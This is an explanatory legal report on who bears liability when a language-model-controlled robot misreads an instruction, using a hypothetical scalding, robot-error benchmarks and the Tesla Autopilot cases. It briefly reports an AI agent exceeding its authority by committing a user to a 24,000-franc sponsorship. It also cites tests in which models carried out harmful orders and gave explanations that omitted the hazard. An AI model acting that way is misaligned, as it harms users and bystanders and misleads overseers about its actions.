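# Who is liable when a language-model-controlled robot misreads an instruction and causes harm

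## The robot, the companies behind it and the questions a court asks

Some robots now take instructions in ordinary language. A person speaks or types a request, a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) works out what it means, and the robot moves. Most of these robots are in factories and laboratories, but a few are in private homes. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, reports that the Californian company Figure placed its third humanoid model in homes for trials in late 2025, and that Unitree was by then selling a home-capable humanoid for $4,900.

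A robot controlled by a language model can misread an instruction and injure someone. Liability, the legal duty to pay for that injury, could fall on the company that made the model, the company that built the model into a robot, or the person who gave the instruction. American law has no special rule for choosing among them.

### From a spoken order to a movement

The chain usually starts with speech recognition, which turns sound from the robot's microphones into text. An error at this step is a mishearing, such as "pan" for "pot". Some newer models process sound directly, without first converting it to text.

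The robot must next interpret the instruction, and engineers arrange this in two main ways. A language model can act as a planner, using the request and camera images to break the job into steps that separate programs carry out. Alternatively, a vision-language-action model can turn camera images and words directly into robot movements, with no written plan in between. Many robots combine the two. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* describes how Google's current family uses one model for communication and task planning and another to convert images and language into motor control.

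A motion controller then drives the motors and keeps the machine upright. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a system with three layers. The top layer, System 2, interprets the scene and the words and sets a goal, such as carrying the bowls to the counter. System 1 uses readings from the cameras, touch sensors and joints to set a target position for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 carries out those targets 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact. It is a trained neural network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 2 passes the goal to System 1 as a set of numbers rather than a sentence, so an investigator cannot simply read it to find out how the robot interpreted the order.

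Later stages in this chain tend not to catch an error of interpretation. For example, a controller that keeps a pot level will do so even if the robot has picked up the wrong pot.

The last part is a safety layer that can slow the machine or cut its power. Engineers normally keep it separate from the language model so that a fault in the model cannot disable it. It typically responds to how fast an arm is moving, how hard it is pressing, how close a person is and whether someone has hit the emergency stop. It is therefore good at catching an arm that swings too hard, but it may not stop a robot that carries the wrong object to the wrong person at an ordinary pace, unless someone has added a heat sensor or a rule about hot liquids.

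### Who supplies which part

This report refers mainly to three parties. The model developer trains and supplies the language model or robot-control model. The integrator builds that model into a robot and sells or installs the robot. The user is the person or business that owns or operates the robot and gives it instructions.

The integrator usually provides the body, the motion controller and the safety layer, and buys many of the parts from other companies. Speech recognition can come from the integrator, the model developer or a third company. When a vision-language-action model controls the joints directly, its developer supplies more of the system, because the same model interprets the instruction and shapes the movement.

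Figure is both the model developer and the integrator of its Helix system, which it describes as handling perception, movement and reasoning on board the robot, so an injured person has one obvious firm to sue. The system is not yet dependable. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports Figure's results for the newer Helix 2.5 on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robots. The robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. These figures count unfinished tasks of every kind, so they do not show how often a robot misunderstood what someone wanted.

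Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo 2, is an example of this divided arrangement, since its model comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) announced the model on 30 July, and The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) shows it controlling Apollo 2's five-fingered hand. Apptronik and Google DeepMind were already partners in March 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) launched the first version in two forms, one that controlled robots directly and one that let robot builders run their own programs using the model's reasoning. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced a later release on 10 November.

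Google DeepMind advertises its model on its *Gemini Robotics* page as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". According to Humanoid.guide, the same trained version ran Apollo 2 with two different makes of hand and also ran a pair of fixed arms with a simple gripper. The developer cannot know every kitchen, hand and stove its model will be used with, and the integrator knows the robot's body but did not train the model. After an accident, much of the argument between the two companies would start from these limits on what each one knew.

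Sometimes a fourth person, a human operator, helps control the robot. A US product liability litigator wrote on the legal-commentary site Mondaq in 2026 that NEO, a home robot sold by 1X, is roughly 60–70% autonomous, with an operator in a virtual-reality headset doing the rest. If that operator misunderstands the owner, the case looks much more like an ordinary one about an employee's mistake.

### The law that applies

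Tort law is the part of civil law that lets a person who has been wrongfully injured claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible, even if the two never made a contract. The plaintiff is the person who brings the claim, and the defendant is the person or company it is brought against. Damages are the money a court orders the defendant to pay, and for a burn they would normally cover medical treatment, lost earnings and pain. The plaintiff generally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, which is a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

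In the United States, tort law is mostly state law. Each state's courts have developed their own rules case by case, and legislatures have changed some of them by statute, so the same accident can lead to different outcomes in different states. Lawyers look for guidance to the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, sets out the rules that American courts follow or, in the Institute's view, should follow. Courts often cite the Restatements, but a rule in one isn't binding until a court adopts it. The most relevant volume here is the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (1998) on products liability. It replaced section 402A of the second Restatement, a 1964 provision that some states still prefer. It also contains special rules for component parts, and a model inside another company's robot may well count as one.

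Ingold found in March 2026 that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the main federal agency for consumer goods, had not finalized any mandatory standard for AI-enabled consumer robots. Without one, a court has to rely on the general theories of liability.

To prove negligence, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take, and caused them a loss as a result. The evidence concerns the parties' conduct, including what a company tested before the sale, how it reacted to earlier complaints, what the owner said and whether the owner was watching. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that courts usually assess harm from a service under negligence. They add that software has features of both services and products, so a model developer can argue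 about which body of law applies.

Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. The evidence in these cases is about the product itself. The American Law Institute recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the design in a particular unit, such as a cracked wrist joint. A design defect is a fault in the design, shared by every unit built to it. The third kind is inadequate instructions or warnings. The injured person need not have bought anything, and Gabison and Xian write that the claim can be brought against anyone in the supply chain. A tendency to misread orders looks most like a design defect, since every robot with the same version of the model would have it. The litigator on Mondaq points out that this would be less clear for robots that keep learning in their owners' homes, because the design in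 use on the day of the accident may differ from the one that left the factory.

Strict liability is a duty to pay without proof of carelessness, but in a product case the plaintiff must still prove a defect. If the alleged defect is in the design, courts may consider what alternative designs existed, an inquiry that Gabison and Xian compare to negligence. US law requires proof of neither carelessness nor a defect for a small group of activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. The standard example is blasting with explosives.

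### The boiling-pot case

A hypothetical accident shows how these rules apply. An integrator sells a household robot that runs a separate developer's language model. The robot's owner has a guest, Anna. There is an empty pot on the table and a pot of boiling water on the stove. The owner says "bring the pot to Anna", meaning the empty one. The robot carries the boiling pot to Anna and scalds her. Her loss is $400,000.

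A robot misreads an instruction when it acts on a meaning that the speaker did not intend and that a sensible listener would not have adopted without asking. The robot in this case did that. The owner's words fit either pot, so the robot's reading was linguistically possible, but a person in that kitchen would have asked which pot, or would have assumed that nobody wants boiling water brought to a guest. If the owner had said "bring Anna the pot from the stove", the robot would have done as it was told and the owner's position would be far worse. The wording would hardly matter if the robot had picked the empty pot and dropped it on Anna's foot, because the fault would then lie in its grip.

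Anna has no contract with anyone involved, so she never agreed to any limits on liability in the integrator's terms of sale. The developer and the integrator probably have a contract with each other, which may settle between them who finally bears the cost.

### No court has decided such a case yet

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a language-model robot misreading an instruction, though an unpublished decision or private settlement could have gone unnoticed. The litigator on Mondaq also describes the first serious home-robot injury lawsuit as yet to come. He or she expects it to resemble the early cases over Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, with long disputes over company data and real doubt about which firm is responsible.

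The real accident closest to Anna's happened on 14 November 2026 in a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. According to The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026), a young boy glanced back while walking and collided with a serving robot, and the hot soup it was carrying gave him second-degree burns on the arm. His guardian argues that the robot should have had covers or guards and should have carried hot dishes lower down. The guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and is reportedly also pursuing a criminal complaint. The injury and the complaint about design are similar to Anna's, but nothing in the account suggests that the robot misunderstood anyone.

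The American disputes are less like Anna's claim because they concern where a robot went, not how it interpreted a sentence. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant is suing Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its delivery robots knocked her to the ground in a university garage in 2023. Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026) adds that a New Jersey cyclist plans to sue over an alleged collision with a robot. These cases may still teach courts something about robots in public places.

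### The questions in order

A court with Anna's claim in front of it would have to answer roughly these questions:

1. What went wrong between the owner's words and the robot's movement, and can Anna prove it?
2. Do the self-driving car cases, the closest body of decisions about machines that act on their own, offer a precedent?
3. Was the robot's design defective?
4. Was the developer, the integrator or the owner careless?
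5. If Anna can prove neither a defect nor carelessness, should anyone have to pay her anyway?
6. How should the model developer and the integrator divide responsibility?
7. Does any of the fault belong to the owner or to Anna, and how much of the $400,000 does each party end up paying?
8. Would the answers change under European Union or British law?

Legislators and insurers also have an interest in who is liable, because liability may affect how much robustness testing firms do. Robustness testing means checking, before and after sale, how a robot behaves when instructions are ambiguous, reworded, incomplete or unsafe. It costs money, and a firm that expects to pay for cases like Anna's has a reason to spend it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends partly on how the cost of testing compares with the payments it could prevent. Evidence of what firms have done is needed to tell whether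 they have tested more because of liability.

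## Establishing how the robot misread the instruction

Anna knows that the robot brought her boiling water, but to recover damages she needs to show why. The reason largely determines which company she should sue. If the speech-recognition software transcribed a word incorrectly, the language model may have responded sensibly to the text it received. The speech supplier is not at fault if the transcript was correct and the model picked the wrong pot.

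### Kinds of error

Some errors start with the instruction itself. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robots that can ask or refuse as well as act, calls an instruction clear if it refers to exactly one thing and has exactly one acceptable way to carry it out, without breaking a safety rule. An ambiguous instruction has at least two acceptable readings that lead to different actions. An infeasible one requires something the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule if the robot takes it literally.

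The integrator's safety rules can affect how a court describes the mistake. "Bring the pot to Anna" looks ambiguous because there were two pots, one empty and one holding boiling liquid. But if the integrator had given the robot a rule against carrying boiling liquid to people, only the empty pot would have been acceptable, and the order would arguably have been clear.

Five kinds of misreading could have led to Anna's burn or a similar injury. The robot could also have read the instruction correctly but hurt her by moving clumsily.

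| Error | How it might happen in the owner's kitchen | Where to look for it | Who has most to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | The owner says "pan" and the software writes "pot" | The sound recording, compared with the transcript | The speech-recognition supplier, or the integrator that chose the microphones |
| Wrong object | The robot takes "the pot" to mean the boiling one | The robot's plan and the camera images | The model developer and the integrator, and perhaps the owner for vague wording |
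| Missed condition or "not" | The owner adds "not the hot one" and the robot brings it anyway | The transcript, compared with the plan | The model developer, unless the integrator's software dropped the words |
| Unsafe order taken literally | The owner asks for the pot on the stove, forgetting that it is boiling | The transcript, the safety rules and the safety layer's records | The owner and the integrator |
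| Habit | The robot has practised fetching pots from the stove and does so whatever it hears | The training data, and tests with different wording | Whoever trained or adapted the model |
| Clumsy movement | The robot picks up the empty pot and drops it on Anna | Joint and force readings | The integrator, or the developer of a vision-language-action model |

These errors can be hard to tell apart. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google reasoning model that accepts streamed sound, video or text directly. When the input is sound, there may be no transcript to compare with the recording, so an investigator may struggle to tell whether the robot misheard the instruction or misinterpreted it. A robot can also understand an unsafe order correctly, as when it brings boiling water to an owner who knowingly asked for it.

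### What the error studies measured

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured these errors in robot models. Many of the studies used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as picking up a can of soup.

Some models hardly use the instruction at all. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions for ten models. Success rates fell by about 25 percentage points on average, less than for most of the other changes they tried, and by only 16 points for OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available model. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. The small drop after rewording is therefore weak evidence that the model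 copes well with ordinary speech, although a developer could present it as proof.

Fang, Feng and colleagues got similar results in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026). OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.4% of one group of tasks when given instructions and 98.2% without them. In another group, where the scene stayed the same and only the words identified the task, removing the instruction cut success from 97.9% to 10.0%. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested the same model over 21,350 trials and found that it ignored the instruction where the layout of the scene predicted the task.

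The likely cause is the training data. A typical scene comes with demonstrations of only a few tasks, so the model can learn what to do from the picture alone. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in such data were linguistically unique.

Fang and colleagues then built 50 tasks that were possible in familiar scenes but that the models had rarely or never practised there. They counted separately how often the gripper touched the named object and how often the robot finished the task, which helps to distinguish a misreading from a clumsy movement. The best of the three main models, π0.5, touched the right object in 30.8% of trials and finished the task in 13.2%. In 60.9% of trials, it completed the well-practised task instead. In 17.6%, the robot touched the right object but still failed. Poor handling probably explains many of those failures, although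 a robot can also carry the right object to the wrong place.

The researchers saw the same behavior on a real robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and on one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The robot then reached the left cup in only 2 of the 10 trials where they asked for it, and the right cup in only 3 of 10.

None of these rates describes everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks that the models had barely practised. It matters more for liability that so little training created the habit. Parada writes that Google's on-device model can typically adapt to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples. An integrator that adapts a model it has bought could introduce the habit itself, and the developer would argue that the integrator had done so.

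The closest evidence on missed conditions comes from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind safety benchmark. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) showed models 164 images, each with a stated limit, such as a maximum of 10 kg per arm. The models had to point to objects the robot could handle within that limit. Depending on the model, they pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The three leading models did much better at naming the most likely injury in a written scenario, averaging 92.3% accuracy. Newer models have replaced all of these, and Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety instructions better than its predecessor. The limits in the test were also standing rules about the robot's body, and a spoken condition such as "not the hot one" may be easier or harder to follow.

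*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, on orders that were dangerous in the scene where the robot received them. The models controlled a simulated arm in 91 household scenes, and carrying out the order would have caused harm in every one. With plainly worded orders, the robot caused the harm in 37.5% of 1,092 trials, declined because of the danger in 28.9%, and failed for some other reason in the remaining third.

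Identifying a danger did not reliably prevent it. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra whether closing a microwave with a cat in the door's path was risky, it answered yes. When they gave it control of the robot arm and told it to close the microwave, its plan was to keep clear of the cat, but it still hit the cat. The simulator could not represent heat, so the researchers counted harm whenever objects reached a dangerous arrangement, such as a box of tissues on a lit burner.

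Robots could avoid some of these errors by asking for clarification, and Yeke, Temirel and colleagues measured how often they do in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026). They wrote 6,069 orders that a robot should question or decline, based on 1,250 images of real scenes. One type, very close to Anna's case, was an order to move "the wooden block" when the table held several. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for planning robot tasks, questioned or declined 16.5% of the orders. The best model tested without special prompting did so for 39.0%.

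Better prompting raised the rate for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 to 93.6%. The integrator often writes the standing instructions that go to the model with every order, so if a few added sentences would have made the robot ask which pot, the integrator will find it harder to put all the blame on the developer. However, the 93.6% covers eight types of faulty order together, and it doesn't measure how often the same prompt would make a robot question clear orders.

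Lawyers should be careful with all of these numbers. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared two tests of how well robot models cope with changed wording and found that their results conflicted. A score for "language robustness" therefore depends heavily on the test's design. Published rates also combine results from many scenes. Chang and colleagues ran each plain order once per model, so their 37.5% does not show how often one model would repeat the same mistake in one kitchen. An investigator needs the records of the accident to find that out.

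### Securing the records

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts should treat the log of the exchange between the person and the AI system as the main evidence. A court would go through the log step by step, looking for where the system departed from what the person had authorized. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The departure is fairly easy to find in this case because he had asked for access and had not agreed to pay for a sponsorship.

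Anna's case is harder because the owner's words applied to both pots. A log would record the words but not what the owner meant by them, so the court would also need the owner's testimony and some evidence of where the pots stood.

Her lawyer should try to secure at least the following:

- The original sound, the camera images, the joint and force readings and any action by the safety layer. These are probably on the robot or on the integrator's servers.
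- Everything the language model received, including the integrator's standing instructions and any earlier conversation. The integrator should have this, and the developer may have a copy.
- Everything the model produced, such as a plan or a command to another program.
- The version and settings of each model in use that day, with the dates of any updates before and after the accident.
- The owner's app history and any recording from a home camera.

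There may be no single company that holds all of this. Hansen and Xu explain that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can pass its plans to any vision-language-action model. Google DeepMind (2026) supplies Gemini Robotics ER 2 to other firms through an application programming interface, which lets their software send it requests. An integrator that uses this service might have the request and the reply but no access to the model's internal workings, while the developer might have those workings but no record of what the arm did next.

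The model version can be the easiest evidence to lose. A developer can update a model on its own servers without anyone touching the robot, and may later withdraw the old version. The integrator can change the model's standing instructions just as easily. An investigator who runs tests after either change will be testing a different product from the one that hurt Anna.

For that reason her lawyer should write to the developer, the integrator and the owner within days, demanding that they preserve their records. In the United States, a party that can reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalize it for destroying that evidence. Once Anna sues, she can use discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant material. She can also seek a court order for records from a company she hasn't sued. European Union law adds its own disclosure duties and presumptions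 for claimants in this position. Yao would go further and make detailed logging part of a developer's duty of care.

A model's written explanation deserves some suspicion. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the models chose their actions first and then wrote a short thought about them. In about half of the harmful trials, the thoughts mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. That proportion comes from trials with reworded orders, but the rewording barely changed the overall rate of harm. A log may therefore record that the robot picked the boiling pot without indicating why.

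### Replaying the instruction

An investigator can feed the recorded sound, images and standing instructions back into the same version of the model to see whether it picks the boiling pot again. Language models usually sample their output, choosing at random among possible continuations according to calculated probabilities, so the same input can lead to different plans. Engineers can switch off most of this randomness, but the robot may not have used that setting on the day. One replay proves very little, so the investigator should run many with the original settings.

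Suppose the model picks the boiling pot in 7 of 100 replays and the empty one in the other 93. The true rate of picking the boiling pot is probably between 3% and 14% (a 95% confidence interval).

This result shows that the model can make the harmful choice from this input when nothing is broken, so the developer could no longer say that only a damaged camera or tampering could explain the accident. It does not show that the model made that choice on the day of the accident. If the log contains the original plan, with the boiling pot in it, it is much better proof and the replays merely support it. The replays matter far more if the log is missing.

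Seven per cent is the chance, before anything has happened, that the model will pick the boiling pot. The court has to decide how likely it is that the model's choice was the cause, given that the robot did bring the boiling pot, and this depends on how common the other possible causes are. If the developer argues that 7% is far below "more likely than not", it is confusing these two probabilities.

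For example, suppose that the only other explanation is a tracking fault, which makes the arm grab the wrong pot after the model has chosen correctly. If tests show that this happens once in 1,000 runs, the probability that the model's choice was to blame is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.001), or about 99%. If the tracking fault happens in 10 runs out of 100, the probability is 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.10), or about 41%, and Anna would lose on this evidence alone. (Both sums ignore the small chance of the two errors happening together.)

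Anna must also connect her burn to something a defendant got wrong. Replays can help if the investigator changes one thing at a time. Suppose Anna blames the integrator for not telling the model to check before it moves hot objects. The investigator adds that instruction and runs another 100 replays. If the model never picks the boiling pot, it probably picked the pot originally because the instruction was missing.

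If the model still picks the boiling pot 4 times with the new instruction, the instruction would have prevented only 3 of the 7 harmful choices, or 43%, so Anna could not say that it would more likely than not have saved her. If the model picks the pot 3 times, the instruction would have prevented 4 of the 7, or 57%, and she could say so. This assumes that the new instruction never causes a harmful choice that the model would otherwise have avoided. American courts have used similar arithmetic in drug and chemical cases, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness. A hundred replays are far too few to distinguish a 3% rate from a 4% rate, so the experts would need thousands.

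A set of replays with no harmful choice would not rule out a model error either. If the model makes the harmful choice 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance that none of 100 replays will show it.

Replays also become less faithful as the task goes on, because the model kept receiving new images as the robot moved. A robot that turned towards the table would have seen different things from one that turned towards the stove. The recorded input is enough to replay the first decision, but replaying later ones requires a simulator or the real kitchen. The two sides should agree on the settings and the number of runs beforehand, so that neither can keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Even then, the replays cannot establish whether a model that makes this choice 7 times in 100 is defective.

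### Inferring a defect or carelessness from the accident

When the records are gone, or show what the robot did but not why, two doctrines in American law may help the plaintiff.

The malfunction doctrine in product liability law lets a plaintiff prove a defect through circumstantial evidence, meaning facts that point to a defect without identifying it. According to *A Broken Theory* (Beglinger, 2019), the plaintiff has to produce evidence that the product malfunctioned, that nobody was using it abnormally and that no other reasonable cause explains the malfunction. Section 3 of the third Restatement contains a similar rule for the kinds of accidents that ordinarily result from a product defect.

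Res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", plays the same role in negligence. It lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that would not normally happen without it, if the evidence indicates that the defendant was responsible. Many courts have traditionally asked whether the defendant had exclusive control of the cause of the harm. Anna would struggle to meet that test, because the developer, the integrator and the owner each controlled part of what happened.

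The malfunction doctrine suits Anna somewhat better. She could probably show that the owner was using the robot normally, since people often leave out details when they give instructions. It is less clear that the robot malfunctioned. The integrator would say that every motor and sensor worked and that the robot brought a pot, as the owner had asked. Anna would also have to rule out other possible causes, such as bad lighting or a mistake by a remote operator, and she could use the logs and replays to eliminate several of them. Even if she succeeded, the inference of a defect would apply most naturally to the finished robot, and so to the integrator that sold it. She would need more evidence to show that the model was already defective when the developer supplied it.

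Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, is much more optimistic about inferring fault. Casey argues that courts have long inferred it from the circumstances of an accident, and that robots now record those circumstances in great detail. Many legal scholars had assumed that a robot's victim would need to find a fault somewhere in millions of lines of software, and some wanted new liability rules for that reason.

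His main example is *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a 2018 lawsuit over a self-driving car in San Francisco. The car, which belonged to GM's subsidiary Cruise, began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour, then returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed the motorcyclist for overtaking unsafely, while the motorcyclist alleged that the car had veered into him. A precise record of each vehicle's position over time could settle much of that dispute without anyone reading the code.

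Casey's argument seems right about movement but weaker about language. A court can compare a car's recorded path with the traffic rules and with what a careful driver would have done, but it has no similar rules for the meaning of "the pot". Jurors may be able to see without an expert that the robot chose the wrong pot, but they would probably need one to decide whether the fault lay in the developer's training, the integrator's instructions or both.

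*Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* shows how inference can fail even when a robot has plainly broken down. Roland Mracek was having his prostate removed with a da Vinci surgical robot, which turns a surgeon's hand movements into smaller, more precise ones. As Beglinger recounts, the robot displayed error messages partway through the operation. The surgical team restarted it and called the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, but could not get it working. After nearly 45 minutes, they switched to conventional instruments to finish the operation. Mracek afterwards suffered bleeding, daily abdominal pain and erectile dysfunction.

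Mracek sued Intuitive under the malfunction doctrine. In 2009, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the claim without a trial, ruling that he had offered no evidence to eliminate other reasonable causes. The court relied on Intuitive's argument that other medical equipment in the operation could have been responsible. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2010. To answer Intuitive's argument, Mracek would probably have needed an engineer to examine the equipment and a doctor to separate the effects of the breakdown from the ordinary risks of the surgery.

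Anna's injury is simpler, because nobody needs a doctor to explain how boiling water causes a burn. She may also have much better records of what the robot was doing. But Mracek could point to error messages that appeared during his operation, while Anna's robot gave no sign that anything was wrong. She would almost certainly need an expert to run the replays and explain them to a jury. Casey's approach could make that evidence more persuasive, but she would probably still need the expert.

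Beglinger accepts that the court in *Mracek* applied the existing law but thinks the law should change. He proposes that when a surgical robot malfunctions in normal use, state courts should infer a defect and presume that there was no other reasonable cause. The manufacturer could still rebut the presumption with evidence. Under a similar rule in Anna's case, the integrator would have to look for another explanation in the logs, many of which it already holds. Anna would first have to persuade a court to extend the rule beyond surgery and to count it as a malfunction when a robot moves smoothly but delivers the wrong pot.

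## Using the self-driving car cases as precedents

Without a ruling on a robot that misread an order, Anna's lawyer would look for decisions about other machines that act on their own, most of which concern cars. The most important is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay damages for a crash that a distracted driver had mostly caused. The victims, like Anna, were bystanders who had bought nothing from the manufacturer.

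### The crash and the verdict in Benavides

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers the car within its lane and controls its speed while the driver stays alert and ready to take over. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries. These facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

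The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or warn McGee about any of them. The only late alert was visual and came 1.65 seconds before the crash, when Autopilot switched itself off.

Tesla also had a record of how McGee used the system. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which lock an inattentive driver out of Autopilot. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the final drive he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have triggered a second.

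Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom decided which of their claims a jury should hear. Tesla argued that McGee was the only legal cause of the crash, since he admitted it was his job to control the car. Bloom disagreed because an injury can have several legal causes, and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision. She let the jury consider whether Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and whether its warnings were inadequate.

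She dismissed two other claims. The plaintiffs had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom rejected this because they had no evidence that McGee's Autopilot differed from the one Tesla meant to build. Anna would have the same problem if she called the misreading a manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs also alleged negligent misrepresentation, a claim for harm caused by careless false statements, but it failed because they had not relied on anything Tesla said. Anna probably never saw the integrator's advertising, so she could not sue over it directly. She could still sue the integrator for failing to warn the owner, because Florida courts allow bystanders to bring that claim.

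In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the loss to Benavides's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's loss at $70 million. Tesla had to pay only its share, which came to $19.5 million and $23.1 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Stempel reports in *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot accident.

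Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (No. 26-10858). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla, still listed the appeal as pending in August, and early September press coverage of Tesla's lawsuits mentioned no ruling. The appeal's status may have changed since then, so it is worth checking the docket before citing the verdict.

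### The features Tesla left out

The plaintiffs' experts said the car should have had three more features: geofencing to limit where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) answered each point in a motion after the trial.

Tesla said that of the more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 geofenced the feature, restricting it to particular roads. Tesla considered the Cadillac's system a different kind because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla also argued that geofencing would deprive drivers of a safety aid on other roads and slow the collection of data for improving it.

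This is probably Tesla's weakest answer. The company told drivers in its manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, and not where pedestrians might be present, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. Federal accident investigators had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after a fatal crash in 2016, and the Cadillac showed that a carmaker could enforce them.

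Tesla said that only four cars had camera monitoring in 2019 and that the usual method was to check for hands on the wheel. McGee's car detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before the crash. That weakens the claim that better monitoring would have saved Benavides, although a driver can have his hands on the wheel and still be looking away from the road.

Tesla's position is stronger on braking. It said no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, because emergency braking was designed to respond to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane. A system that also reacted to objects beside the road might brake for nonexistent hazards and cause a rear-end collision. The car had detected the Tahoe only through "shadow mode", which gathers data for future features and cannot control the brakes.

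Tesla relied most on the fact that McGee had his foot on the accelerator. It argued that no ordinary buyer would expect a car to stop while the driver was accelerating.

Four trade bodies made a broader argument in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They pointed out that nobody claims every car needs these three features. Tesla had to pay because it offered Autopilot without them, so it might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. They warned that other companies will respond by leaving out useful technology.

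This argument has some force, but it doesn't address the plaintiffs' main theory, that Autopilot itself made drivers complacent. If it did, it is reasonable to expect safeguards from the company that created the problem. The evidence that Autopilot had made McGee himself complacent was weaker. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that she could not know whether he would have picked up his phone in a car without Autopilot.

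The punitive award may be the part most at risk on appeal. Florida allows such awards against carmakers only for a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Tesla's supporters say a carmaker cannot meet that test if its car met every industry standard. They rely on *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff in another Autopilot case seek punitive damages. Bloom distinguished that decision because she had more evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have reduced it.

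The size of the award is also in dispute. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which would permit up to $387 million. Tesla and the trade bodies would apply it only to the $42.6 million that Tesla owes, for a maximum of $127.7 million. They also argue that the US Constitution requires a lower limit, perhaps no more than the compensation itself. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the lower cap.

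### Cases with a safety driver, or no driver at all

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, and the person at the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was a paid safety driver, not a customer like McGee. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez had been looking away from the road for much of the journey.

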